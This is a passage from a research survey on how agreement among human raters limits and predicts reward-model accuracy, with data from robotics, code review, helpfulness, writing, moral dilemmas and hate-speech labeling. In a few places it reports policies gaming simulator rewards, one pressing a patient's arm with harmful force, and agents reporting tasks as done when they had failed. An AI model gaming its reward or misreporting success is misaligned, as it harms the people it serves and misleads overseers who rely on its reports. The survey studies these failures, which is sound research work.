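The two low correlations have opposite causes. For the care tasks, the simulator had better information than the raters. Raters gave the robot arm credit for reaching the person and holding a plausible position, but from the camera's distance they often couldn't see whether the tool was touching its target, and they couldn't see how hard it pressed. One policy that scored well on the environment's standard reward pressed on a patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Two raters watching the same video lack the same information, so they can agree and both be wrong.

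The raters probably judged the humanoid better than the simulator did. The simulator rewarded upright forward movement, which policies achieved by flailing. To confirm that the reward was at fault, the researchers wrote simple programs that made the robot hop along backwards or rock in place, and these earned comparable rewards. When asked whether the movement looked natural, the raters gave the lowest possible answer in 70 of 73 cases. Someone who took the simulator's score as the truth would have concluded from the 0.26 that the raters were unreliable.

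The study is small, and both raters knew its purpose. Their correlation of 0.83 covers all four groups together, so it can't show whether they agreed less on the tasks where their ratings differed most from the simulator. They agreed less about naturalness overall, with a correlation of 0.54.

The researchers also used Claude Opus 5 as a judge. On clips of poor performances, its ratings were about as close to the simulator's score as people's were. On clips of good performances, Claude's ratings were off by 0.42 on average, compared with about 0.23 for people's. A judge with this weakness would be least useful late in training, when the policy is good and the remaining improvements are small.

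### Whether a program works

In programming, tests can replace raters. In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) trained verifiers, which are models that read programs and predict which one is correct without running them. They gave each verifier lists of two to five solutions to a contest problem, and exactly one solution in each list passed every test. The other solutions each passed fewer than half the tests in the easy lists and 70–90% in the hard lists.

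A program gets nearly the same test results each time it runs, so the labels have almost no random disagreement. The tests can still be wrong, but the team kept only problems whose tests had identified both correct and incorrect programs more than 90% of the time. This consistency in the labels did not guarantee an accurate verifier. One that answered without written reasoning found the correct program in 38.8% of easy lists on new problems, compared with 32.1% for guessing.

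Written reasoning was of little benefit to verifiers with 1.5 billion parameters but became essential at 14 billion, especially on the hard lists, even though the labels were the same. Near-perfect agreement raises the maximum accuracy a model can reach, but how close the model gets depends on whether it can work out the answer from its input.

### Whether a reviewer would accept a fix

A program can pass its tests and still be unacceptable. Earlier studies inspected bug fixes that had passed the tests in Defects4J, a standard collection of bugs, and judged only 52–63% of them correct, depending on the repair system. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied how well reviewers agree on such judgements. The team worked at Google and did most of the reviewing itself.

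In a first experiment, three reviewers judged 52 AI-written fixes for five bugs. Every fix passed the test that had exposed the bug. Before judging, each reviewer saw the bug report and the fix Google had used, then wrote a rubric listing what a valid fix must do. The table shows how much the verdicts depended on the rubric.

| Who judged, and with which rubric | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Three reviewers, each with their own rubric | 0.31 |
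| The same reviewer with two different rubrics | 0.35 to 0.49 |
| Two reviewers with the same rubric | 0.53 to 0.84 |
| Three new reviewers with shared, improved rubrics | 0.66 |

Two people using the same rubric agreed with each other more than one person's verdicts agreed across two rubrics. Most of the disagreement therefore came from different ideas of what a fix should do, such as whether it may include unnecessary changes. Clearer instructions can remove this kind of disagreement by settling the question in advance, but if the rubric is wrong, reviewers who follow it will agree on the wrong verdict.

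For their main test, Shi and colleagues had three reviewers judge each of 115 fixes for 48 bugs, using shared rubrics, and then discuss any disagreements. All the fixes had passed the relevant test, but the reviewers rejected 71. They had been unanimous on 81 fixes before discussion. Of the 34 disputes, 15 arose because someone had overlooked a requirement, nine concerned unnecessary changes, eight came from unclear rubrics, and only two were about whether the code worked.

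The team then gave the same rubrics to Gemini 2.5 Pro and compared its verdicts with the reviewers' final ones. The counts below follow from the team's reported error rates.

| Fixes | Judge matched reviewers | Rejecting every fix would match |
|---|---|---|
| 81 with unanimous reviewers | 71 (88%) | 46 (57%) |
| 34 with disputed verdicts | 19 (56%) | 25 (74%) |

Here, reviewers' agreement on each fix clearly predicted how accurately the judge matched their verdicts. Of the 34 disputed fixes, the judge accepted 22, while the reviewers ended up accepting only nine. The judge erred systematically toward leniency on these fixes and would have been more accurate if it had rejected them all.

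Computer-use agents, which operate ordinary software to carry out a user's instructions, pose a similar problem for judges. In *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), three people judged whether each of 1,019 runs had succeeded, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The team built a hard set of 284 runs, mostly from those on which the three had disagreed. The best of 27 AI judges scored below 70% on this set, and the average was 52%. Like Gemini, these judges erred mainly by marking failed runs as successes, particularly when the agent had reported that the task was done.

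Neither study can show how much of the drop comes from judges' errors and how much from doubtful labels. Another group of reviewers might have reached different verdicts in some cases, even after discussion. The tests don't help, at least for the Google fixes, because every fix had passed them.

### Whether code is readable and well made

Tests do not measure how readable code is. In *Learning a Metric for Code Readability*, Buse and Weimer (2010) collected ratings of short pieces of code from 120 people and trained a model on simple features of the text. The model was about 80% effective at predicting readability judgements and did better than the average human, presumably because it pooled many people's ratings.

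In a rare comparison with outside measures, the scores from the study's model also correlated strongly with how often programmers changed the code and with two records of its defects. This suggests that raters were responding to something that matters beyond taste, though complexity could make code both harder to read and more prone to bugs without either causing the other.

*Toward Reusable Science with Readable Code and Reproducibility* (2021) reports that any two people's ratings of code had an average correlation of only 0.23, while the model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.39 with each person's ratings. If each rating is the code's true average rating plus independent noise, a model that knew the true average would have a correlation with one rater equal to the square root of the correlation between raters, which is 0.48 here. The model's 0.39 would then mean a correlation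 of about 0.8 with the true average.

That is a good result for a quality on which people barely agree, and further evidence that low agreement need not prevent learning. The result may overstate the model's performance, because the researchers built the model from the same survey of raters. If the model was trained on some of the code used in the comparison, it would do less well on new code.

*When Single Agent Is Enough* (2026) uses AI judges to count problems in code changes on 18 dimensions of quality. To check the judges, two researchers with long experience of Java counted the problems in 100 changes by hand. The correlation between their counts and the judges' ranged from 0.395 to 0.684, depending on the dimension.

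Whether 0.395 is a poor result depends on how closely two experienced developers would agree. If their counts had a correlation of only 0.16, the square-root rule would limit any judge's correlation with either of them to 0.40, and 0.395 would be close to the best possible. If their correlation was 0.8, the limit would be 0.89 and the judge would be far below it. An agreement figure for each dimension would show how close the judge is to its limit. HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset with a separate code portion, allows a more direct comparison between code and other domains.

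Instead of hiring raters, developers could use the millions of public decisions by GitHub maintainers to merge or reject proposed changes. But *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) reviews evidence that these decisions reflect more than the code. A study of 659,501 proposals found that the author's past dealings with the project and social ties to its maintainers raised the chance of a merge more than including tests did. In another study, maintainers merged 37% of proposals from bots and 73% of those from people. The bots' code may have been worse, so that gap alone does not prove bias.

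A reward model that sees only the code cannot directly learn who wrote it, so favoritism toward known contributors would act partly like random disagreement. If those contributors shared a recognizable style, the disagreement would follow a pattern. Either way, a merge is weak evidence of quality. *Merged, Not Measured* also cites a 2026 study of 1,210 merged bug fixes, which found that being merged was a poor indicator of the quality of the code that followed.

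## Helpfulness, tone and ethics, where raters are the only standard

No simulator or test suite can show whether an answer is helpful, a story is well told or a remark is hateful. Researchers can only compare a reward model's choices with people's choices, and people's choices with each other. Both agreement rates therefore depend on who the raters were and which pairs they saw, and a reward model that learns its raters' mistakes is scored as correct when it repeats them.

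### The 2022 figures for helpfulness

In 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic each described a chatbot trained on human comparisons. Researchers still quote the two agreement rates as typical of helpfulness.

OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3, to follow instructions. It hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test, which covered how well they recognized harmful outputs and how sensitive they were to the preferences of different groups. Each contractor ranked four to nine responses to a prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. OpenAI then split them into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the preferences of contractors they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy,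 and those of the group left out with 69.6% accuracy.

The model could have been as much as 11 points short of the human limit, even though its 72.4% accuracy nearly matched the raters' 72.6% agreement. By the formula given earlier, that rate of agreement allows an accuracy ceiling anywhere from 72.6% to 83.6%. The 2.8-point drop on unfamiliar raters directly measures generalization across people, which few studies do. The drop may be small because all the contractors worked from the same detailed instructions and could ask OpenAI questions in a shared chat room. A second team of contractors, whom OpenAI did not screen, agreed with each other even more often, at 77.3%, so the screening test probably doesn't explain the high agreement.

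Anthropic gave its raters much more freedom, largely letting them decide what "helpful" meant. Crowdworkers chatted with a model about any text-based task. At each turn, they chose the more helpful of two responses or, when they were trying to provoke bad behavior, the more harmful one. Anthropic chose its regular workers mainly by how well they wrote and how varied their conversations were, and dropped comparisons in which the worker reported only the weakest preference. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and these crowdworkers.

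Anthropic's final reward model was 74% accurate on responses from a model not yet trained on comparisons, 70% on responses that an earlier reward model had picked from several samples, and 67% on responses from models trained with RLHF. Anthropic attributes the decline to good responses being harder to tell apart. Selection may also have contributed, because two responses picked by the same reward model differ mainly in ways that model could not score. A later model trained on similar data may have the same weakness, even if people see the difference clearly. A single agreement rate for the whole dataset cannot separate these explanations.

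Anthropic's raters agreed less than OpenAI's, yet its reward model was slightly more accurate on the easiest of its three test sets. This is weak evidence against agreement as a predictor, because too much else differed. OpenAI measured agreement within one trained team, while Anthropic measured it between two groups that understood the task differently. Anthropic's reward model was also more than eight times the size of OpenAI's, and its data left out the weakest preferences.

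An accuracy of 74% is compatible with 63% agreement, because accuracy at that agreement rate can be as high as 75.5%. On the roughly 320 pairs that Anthropic's researchers labeled, the largest reward model agreed with them slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. A model that has pooled many workers' choices should have this advantage over any one worker.

Matching the crowdworkers was not always desirable. They often preferred responses containing web links that did not work, despite instructions that lying isn't helpful. In a separate test with an answer key, the reward model scored 86% and humans averaged 75%. But in each of its three most confident errors, the model scored a polished, subtly misleading answer above an admission of ignorance. One of these answers explained the American electoral system and gave the wrong number of electors.

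### What the 63% conceals

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on Anthropic's comparisons and averaged the models' reward margins for each pair. For about a quarter of the training pairs, the average margin favored the response that the crowdworker had rejected, even though the models had been trained on those labels.

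The team sorted the validation pairs by this average margin, divided them into groups of 500, and had GPT-4 judge each pair. GPT-4 matched the original label on 95.6% of pairs in the group with the highest margins, 54.4% in the group with margins near zero, and 16.4% in the group with the most negative margins, where the models scored the rejected reply higher. In one pair with a margin near zero, both replies to someone who wants an outdoor running routine ask what kind they have in mind.

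The dataset therefore mixes clear pairs, close pairs and pairs whose labels look wrong. The last group is the hardest to interpret because each pair has only one human label. The worker may have made a mistake or held a minority view. GPT-4 and the reward models could also share a preference that the worker did not have, such as one for longer answers.

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, collected new human judgements of 720 of Anthropic's pairs, half about helpfulness and half about harm. They recruited 33 people through a graduate computer science course and assigned two to each pair. The instructions were deliberately vague about what counts as quality. The two raters gave the same verdict, including ties, on 59% of pairs, and their weighted kappa was 0.40.

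The same people also scored each response separately, at a different time. Preferences derived from those scores had a similar kappa of 0.38, but only about a quarter of the items that looked ambiguous in one format also looked ambiguous in the other. The sizes of the disagreements in the two formats had a correlation of 0.2. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that ambiguity depends more on how researchers pose the question than on the item.

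That conclusion is probably too strong. Whether two people disagree is a noisy measure of an item's ambiguity, so the overlap would be low even if the format made no difference. Around 10% of items were ambiguous in one format and 13% in the other, so unrelated sets would overlap by about 11%, less than half the overlap the study found. The result is still a reason not to label a pair "ambiguous" because two raters split on it once.

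### More recent helpfulness data

Agreement in newer datasets is in the same range as in the 2022 studies, even when the raters are experts. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts from a pool of 16 compared each of 5,651 pairs of long research reports written in answer to Chinese and English queries. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time, for a kappa of 0.428. Agreement was highest on law and regulation (kappa 0.503) and lowest on daily life (0.371) and the arts (0.348).

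The researchers trained a model to write scoring criteria for each query, and the resulting scores picked the preferred report 65.7% of the time. They treat the experts' 71.4% agreement rate as a practical upper bound and conclude that most of the remaining errors come from ambiguous pairs. Their figures don't support this, because at that agreement rate the ceiling against a single expert could be anywhere from 71.4% to 82.7%. If the test labels are the majority choices of the three experts, the ceiling could be as high as 92%. The model may therefore have been anywhere from about six to more than 25 points below it.

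*HREF* (2024) measures human agreement on 11 types of instruction-following task. The researchers recruited native English speakers with university degrees through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and collected four judgements of each pair. They measured agreement by comparing each person's choice with the others'. Agreement averaged 67.0% and ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% across task types. GPT-4 Turbo, used as a judge without training on these preferences, averaged 64.8%, or 66.4% when it was also given a human-written answer.

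The judge tended to do better on the types of task where people agreed more. Across the 11 types, the correlation between human agreement and the judge's agreement with people was 0.62, rising to 0.81 when the judge saw the human-written answer. Part of this correlation is automatic, because the researchers calculated both rates from the same votes, and a lopsided vote is easier for any rater to match. On three of the 11 types, GPT-4 Turbo matched people more often than they matched each other, even without the human-written answer.

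### Trained staff and outside raters

The choice of raters can matter as much as the choice of task. The Chinese company Baichuan had two groups judge the same 209 pairs of responses from one of its models, on topics including general knowledge, logic, tables and mathematics. One group was highly educated staff with several rounds of annotation training, and the other was raters hired from the general public. Both groups could call a tie. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) reports that the two groups gave the same verdict on 70% of pairs and chose opposite winners on 4.5%. On the remaining quarter, one group picked a winner and the other called a tie.

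The company then had an AI judge, built mainly on GPT-4, label 85 pairs, picked mainly because the two human groups disagreed about them. The judge matched the trained staff on 64% of the pairs and the outside raters on 44%. Yan and colleagues compare this 64% with the 70% as evidence that AI raters agree with experts less often than hired raters do, but the 70% covers the full set. The outside raters did not match the staff on any of the disputed pairs, so an AI judge that matched the staff on 64% of a mostly disputed sample probably did better than the outside raters.

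The judge's rates of matching the two groups add up to 108%. It cannot match both groups on a pair they disagree about, so they must have agreed on a few of the 85 pairs. The test is therefore weak evidence of how often GPT-4 would match either group on ordinary pairs. But it does show that a model's measured accuracy can differ by 20 points depending on whose choices developers use as the standard.

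### Tone and style

Experts often disagree about whether writing is good. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) collects agreement figures from many fields. In one study it covers, three experts from a panel of ten judged each of 48 stories on pass-or-fail tests. Kappa was 0.39 for structure and pacing, 0.37 for literary devices, 0.31 for character, and 0.27 for coherence and exposition. Manuscript reviewers agreed even less, with an average kappa of 0.17 across 48 studies.

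Agreement about fiction is sometimes higher. Experts deciding whether a story had an unreliable narrator reached a kappa of 0.72 on 817 texts. They were looking for a particular device, whereas readers asked "is this well paced?" each have to set their own standard.

Annotators can also agree often about general quality if one story is clearly better. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), three expert annotators compared stories from a small model before and after training. Pairs of annotators agreed on 76.8% to 84.8% of the 500 comparisons, at least as often as OpenAI's contractors had agreed about helpfulness.

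Reward models vary just as widely. The best one in *LitBench* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter language model trained on people's preferences between stories, matched held-out human preferences 78% of the time and did better than much larger general-purpose models without such training. Models were less accurate when they wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict, although written reasoning generally helps with code and mathematics.

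In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested several models on two sets of Chinese writing preferences from Alibaba. The first set has 1,036 comparisons and covers essays, workplace copy and literary writing. The second has 831 and covers everyday messages, such as texts to friends and social media posts, where tone accounts for much of the quality. The table also gives each model's accuracy on RewardBench, the general test mentioned earlier.

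| Model | Creative writing | Everyday messages | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's reward model, trained partly on writing preferences | 64.7% | 62.8% | 92.9% |
| Skywork-Reward, a general reward model | 56.4% | 56.3% | 94.3% |
| INF-ORM, a general reward model | 56.6% | 54.0% | 95.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge | 53.0% | 46.8% | 84.2% |

Two reward models scored nearly perfectly on the general test but only a few points better than guessing on writing. Alibaba's model, trained on about 200,000 comparisons, some 30,000 of them about writing, scored around eight points higher than the other two on writing. So the preferences contained a pattern that general training had missed. Some of the pattern may be specific to Alibaba's raters or to Chinese, and the outside models had presumably trained on less data from either.

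Whether 64.7% is a poor result depends on how often raters agree. If two raters agreed on 60% of these pairs, the ceiling for predicting a single rater's choices would be between 60% and 72%, and the model would be close to it. If they agreed on 80%, the model would be far below the ceiling.

In the TASTE study of image preferences, most of the difficulty seems to come from disagreement among designers, since even a perfect model could match a new designer at most 69.5% of the time.

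In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) also measured both agreement and accuracy. They studied respectful movement rather than polite wording, but "respectful" is as open to interpretation as "polite". At the University of Waterloo, 21 people watched the same 50 clips of computer-controlled characters picking apples and collecting garbage on a small grid. Each character owned one of four orchards. The participants judged whether the main character behaved respectfully, and their kappa was 0.336.

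The participants' explanations suggest why it was low. They mentioned 12 different features, such as staying in one's own orchard or picking up garbage before apples. One person used a single feature, and three people used seven each. Only one pair of participants used the same set of features.

The researchers then trained models to predict the verdicts, using a measure on which guessing scores 50%. A small neural network trained on 30 labels from one person averaged 59% on that person's other clips. A network trained on everyone's labels together scored 48%. In the best method, each person discussed a few clips with the language model GPT-3.5 and responded to its suggestions about what they might be looking for. GPT-3.5 then used the conversation to judge new clips and scored 68%. Without the part of the conversation that prompted reflection, it scored 59%.

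Differences in how people define respect can't fully explain the pooled network's failure. Blair and colleagues take the failure as a sign of such differences, which clearly exist, but a kappa of 0.336 means that the participants agreed well above chance, so there was a majority view that the pooled network failed to learn. It had 21 times as many labels as the individual networks, but everyone had judged the same clips, so the extra labels probably added little variety.

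Raters therefore find it hard to agree on style, which sets a low limit on the accuracy of any model that treats all raters alike. General reward models also miss style preferences that a model trained on suitable data can learn. Researchers discovered this second problem only when they trained models on writing preferences or on one person's judgements, since low agreement alone would not have revealed it.

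### Moral dilemmas

People often agree more about ethics than about style, at least when the choice is simple. In the SCRUPLES data described earlier, people scored much higher when choosing the less ethical of two short actions than when judging long anecdotes about real conflicts. The anecdotes allow more verdicts, which lowers the score, but they also leave more to interpret, such as who knew what and who started it.

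Blair and colleagues ran a second study using dilemmas adapted from the Moral Machine, an experiment on self-driving cars. The car must either stay on course or swerve, and each choice harms a different group of pedestrians or passengers. The groups vary in age, species, social status and whether they are obeying the law. Nine people judged the same 50 dilemmas, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.46. The table shows how well different methods predicted their choices in dilemmas kept out of training.

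| Method | Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 with a person's examples and explanations | 6 dilemmas per person | 53% |
| GPT-3.5 after a reflective conversation | 6 dilemmas per person | 65% |
| One network per person, shown images of the dilemmas | 30 dilemmas per person | 67% |
| One network per person, given a list of 26 features | 30 dilemmas per person | 79% |
| One network for everyone, with either kind of input | 30 dilemmas from each of 9 people | 77% |

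The researchers designed the reflective conversation to help people work out what they think. It raised accuracy by 12 points over the same language model without the conversation, but with nine participants, the true gain could be anywhere from 4 to 27 points. The 53% is the result of a weaker method, not the chance level, though the two are close.

If chance agreement was near 50%, a kappa of 0.46 means that two participants agreed about 73% of the time. The ceiling for a model that treats everyone alike is then between 73% and 84%, and the shared network's 77% is within that range. GPT-3.5's 65% is below it, which is due more to the method than to the difficulty of predicting moral judgments. A very simple network did much better when given a list of who was in danger and who was breaking the law.

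Pooling worked here but failed for respect. Blair and colleagues attribute this to the higher agreement in the second study. But kappa rose only from 0.34 to 0.46, while the pooled network's accuracy rose from chance to 77%. The form of the input probably mattered too. The 26 features directly encode most of what the participants said they cared about, while a network given the orchards' raw movements has to learn to detect that a character has crossed a boundary. Participants in both studies were mostly young adults from one university, and a wider sample might have agreed less about either question.

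### From "is this wrong?" to "does this break the rule?"

Changing the question can raise agreement far more than changing the raters. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20 to label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?". The second received detailed guidelines and answered whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The third answered the same question with only a short definition.

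The last two columns in the table are estimates from the published agreement rates and kappas. One is the accuracy of a model that gives every post the more common label, and the other is the highest accuracy the agreement rate allows.

| Question | Agreement rate | Kappa | Always the common label | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal feeling | 73.9% | 0.20 | 80% | 85% |
| Criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 | 83% | 97% |
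| Criteria, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 | 80% | 84% |

Reading the posts could raise a model's accuracy by at most about five points when people reported their feelings, and by up to 14 under the detailed guidelines. A developer who looked only at accuracy might be content with 80% on the question about feelings, but a program that ignored the posts could achieve that.

The third group shows that the detail was essential, because mentioning "criteria" and giving a brief definition left agreement as low as asking for personal feelings. Röttger and colleagues suggest that people with little guidance fall back on their own views. Their experiment covers only labeling, so it does not show how accurate a model trained on each group's labels would have been.

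*TenetBench* (Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues, 2026), a study of professional ethics, has figures for both people and a model. It takes clauses from 15 Russian-language codes of conduct, for professions including notaries, auditors, nurses and journalists. An AI pipeline wrote requests that would lead an assistant to break a particular clause. For example, a procurement officer might ask for a text justifying the choice of a supplier. Three specialists read each answer next to the clause and judged whether the two conflicted. An adjudicator settled the cases they left open.

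All three specialists gave the same verdict on 75% of the 1,860 items. Agreement between pairs of specialists, measured with Gwet's AC1, ranged from 0.73 to 0.84. AC1 is a chance-corrected coefficient that stays high when almost all the labels are the same, so these values are not comparable with the kappas above. On one set of harmless requests, for instance, the judge and the specialists had an AC1 of 0.98 on one question but a kappa of 0.545.

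The AI judge was a prompted language model that the researchers froze before any specialist labeled an item. On the 1,200 items with conflicting requests, its verdicts agreed with the final human labels at an AC1 of 0.915 and a kappa of 0.839. It matched the final labels more closely than the specialists matched each other, partly because each label combined several people's judgements.

A judge could achieve this by finding a breach in any answer that sounds improper, regardless of the clause. To test for this, Anichkov and colleagues took 300 answers that the judge had found in breach and replaced the clause with one from another profession's code. The judge changed its verdict to "not violated" for 91% of the answers. The figure was 69% when the replacement came from the same code, but some of those clauses did apply to the answer. So the judge was mostly responding to the stated rule.

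Raters also agree more about facts when the questions are narrow. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* collects kappas of 0.68 for people verifying individual claims, 0.38 among three professional fact-checkers in one study, and 0.52 between two fact-checking outlets in another. The professionals presumably had more expertise, so the annotation rules probably explain some of the difference.

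### Clearer rules or several answers

Better instructions can raise agreement. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test of reward models that handle images and text, revised its rater instructions after a disappointing first round. The share of answers on which all three raters agreed about correctness then rose from 61% to 75%, and the share of comparisons without disagreement rose from 63% to 75%. The Google reviewers described earlier also agreed much more about bug fixes when they shared a rubric.

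Röttger and colleagues call this the prescriptive approach. Its main advantage is that disagreements can be fixed, since either a rater has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are unclear. Written rules also let outsiders see what the model is learning and object to it. A social media company needs this kind of data because its moderators must apply one policy however they feel about a post.

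Someone has to choose the rule, however, and people with minority views may have no say in it. High agreement then shows only that raters can follow the instructions. If users judge a moderation model by their own feelings, their lower agreement with each other still limits how accurately it can match their judgments, however well it has learned the policy.

Many standards are also hard to turn into rules. Anichkov and colleagues examined 745 clauses from professional codes and found that the text of an answer could break only 155 of them, about one in five. A third of the clauses contained no requirement, and others praised qualities such as integrity without defining them.

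*Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) found that people label the same item differently when asked whether it has a certain feature and when asked whether it violates a rule about that feature. For example, someone who agrees that a dog looks aggressive may still not think it breaks a rule against aggressive dogs. Models trained on the factual labels misjudged violations. Developers who want a model to apply a rule should therefore ask raters about the rule itself, rather than break it down into factual questions.

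The other response is to accept that several answers are reasonable and record them all, which Röttger and colleagues call the descriptive approach. It suits questions where developers want to know the range of opinion. But a handful of raters cannot represent a population, and covering more people usually means covering fewer items. Röttger and colleagues cite a study of toxic language in which 641 people gave labels for only 15 texts.

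Recording every answer also makes mistakes harder to find. Without a rule, a careless label looks the same as an unusual opinion, and as Ghafouri and colleagues argue, some ratings may not express an opinion at all. Kappa no longer measures quality in such data, because a low value could reflect either a divided public or inattentive raters.

Röttger and colleagues consider both approaches legitimate and object mainly to datasets that follow neither. Anthropic's 2022 comparisons come close to following neither. The company let each worker decide what "helpful" meant, as in a survey of opinions, but then trained a single reward model as if the answers shared one standard. OpenAI wrote detailed instructions for each task and reported agreement about ten points higher. Some of that gap arises because OpenAI measured agreement among colleagues and Anthropic measured it between two separate groups,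 but the instructions probably account for part of it.

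## Whether agreement predicts accuracy from one domain to another

Comparing published figures across domains is an unreliable way to test whether agreement predicts accuracy, because the studies differed in their raters, their pairs, and how they handled ties and filtering. Each of these differences can move an agreement rate by more than ten points. A few studies each compare two to eleven domains under one protocol, but their results conflict.

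### How study design changes the figures

Differences in pair difficulty can make agreement and accuracy rise together across domains, even when the domains themselves are equally easy to judge. Suppose that in both code and writing, 95% of people prefer the favorite in a clear pair and 60% prefer it in a close one. If 70% of the code pairs are clear but only 30% of the writing pairs are, two raters will agree 79% of the time on code and 64% on writing. The highest accuracy a model can expect will be 84.5% on code and 70.5% on writing. Code will look easier to agree on and to learn only because the researchers collected clearer pairs for it.

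The choice of raters can matter even more. Trained staff and crowdworkers might judge the same pairs, with staff choosing the favorite 90% of the time and crowdworkers 70%. Two staff members would then agree on 82% of pairs, two crowdworkers on 58%, and a staff member and a crowdworker on 66%.

Suppose two raters, judging independently, each call a tie on 20% of pairs and choose the favorite on 80% of the rest. They give the same verdict on 47.5% of all pairs. The agreement rate is 68% if researchers drop every pair that either rater called a tie, and 79.5% if they count a tie as agreeing with any verdict.

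Filtering can hide a real difference in agreement between domains. Suppose 75% of people prefer the more popular response in every code pair, and 65% do in every writing pair. Two raters then agree 62.5% of the time on code and 54.5% on writing. If three people judge each pair and the researchers keep only the unanimous ones, agreement becomes 100% in both domains. A perfect model would still match 96% of the remaining labels for code and only 86% for writing, and the published agreement rates could not predict that difference.

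### Accuracy by strength of preference

Meta's 2023 paper *Llama 2* shows how much pair difficulty matters within a single domain. Raters chose the better of two responses and said how much better it was. Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety and reported each model's accuracy on held-out comparisons.

| Rater's stated preference | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
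| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All comparisons | 63.2% | 64.5% |

Accuracy on helpfulness varies by 26 points with the strength of the preference, while helpfulness and safety differ by only 1.3 points overall. The overall gap is misleading because the two tests had different mixes of strengths. The safety model was more accurate at every strength, by up to 14 points, so the safety test must have contained a larger share of close pairs. With the same mix as the helpfulness test, the safety model would have scored between 68.0% and 69.4%, five or six points ahead of the helpfulness model.

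Strength of preference is an imperfect measure of difficulty because it comes from the same person whose choice the model has to predict. Someone who says "significantly better" may also have read the responses more carefully.

### Four domains in HelpSteer3

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), NVIDIA's successor to HelpSteer2, covers four domains with nearly the same procedure. It contains 40,476 comparisons of chatbot responses, each judged by three to five people on a six-point scale with no option for a tie. Raters of science and engineering (STEM) questions needed a relevant degree, and raters of code needed experience as software engineers.

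The team filtered the votes and dropped disputed samples much as it had for HelpSteer2. The table gives quadratic-weighted kappa for the filtered data. The fourth column gives an estimate of the average squared difference between two raters' answers, calculated from kappa and the spread of the preferences. The last two columns give the scores of reward models each trained on a single subset, starting from the same 70-billion-parameter language model.

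| Training subset | Samples | Kappa after filtering | Squared difference between raters | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | 0.896 | 0.87 | 77.1% | 69.7% |
| STEM | 4,918 | 0.894 | 0.90 | 78.4% | 68.9% |
| Code | 8,857 | 0.897 | 0.76 | 73.5% | 72.0% |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | 0.857 | 0.83 | 82.4% | 69.4% |

These kappas are a poor guide to how often raters agreed before filtering. In HelpSteer2-Preference, similar filtering raised kappa from 0.489 to 0.843. A domain with more disagreement would lose more samples but could still end up with a kappa near 0.9, so the share of samples removed from each subset would be a better guide.

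Only the multilingual subset has a notably lower kappa, even though its raters' answers differed from each other by about as much as those of the other raters. The multilingual raters gave fewer strong preferences, which lowers the disagreement expected by chance and therefore lowers kappa. Wang and colleagues suggest that their preferences were milder because a different company managed them and because the prompts, which came from an older collection, may have been easier. Both the raters and the pairs therefore differed between domains, even within one dataset.

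The treatment of ties also affects the paper's comparison with its predecessor. The paper reports an overall kappa of 0.890, against 0.878 for HelpSteer2-Preference. The 0.890 figure includes samples whose average preference rounded to zero, but the HelpSteer2-Preference paper excluded them when it calculated 0.878. The kappa for HelpSteer2-Preference was 0.843 with those samples included.

On RM-Bench, the order of the four subsets by score is the reverse of their order by kappa. On JudgeBench, the two orders nearly match, with a rank correlation of 0.8. Neither result means much, because three of the four kappas are within 0.003 of each other. Both benchmarks also mostly test whether a model can tell a correct answer from an incorrect one, not how accurately it predicts preferences on held-out comparisons from the same domain.

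High agreement among raters does not guarantee that a model will do well on a standard they did not apply, or applied only in part. The code subset had the highest kappa, yet the model trained on it scored only 65.5% on RM-Bench's code questions, below the models trained on STEM (68.5%) and multilingual data (66.8%). NVIDIA had told raters of code to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, but RM-Bench tests only correctness. The code model's accuracy was 94.0% when the correct response was also longer or better formatted, but 52.2%, little better than guessing, when the incorrect response had that advantage.

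### Objective and subjective preferences

Skywork AI, a company that releases open reward models, compared human and machine labels on objective and subjective preferences (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025, *Skywork-Reward-V2*). The objective comparisons were mostly about facts, mathematics, code or specialist knowledge. The team had its human-verified comparisons relabeled in several ways and measured how often the new labels matched the verified ones.

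| Who labeled the comparisons | Objective | Subjective |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labeled examples | 93% | 84% |

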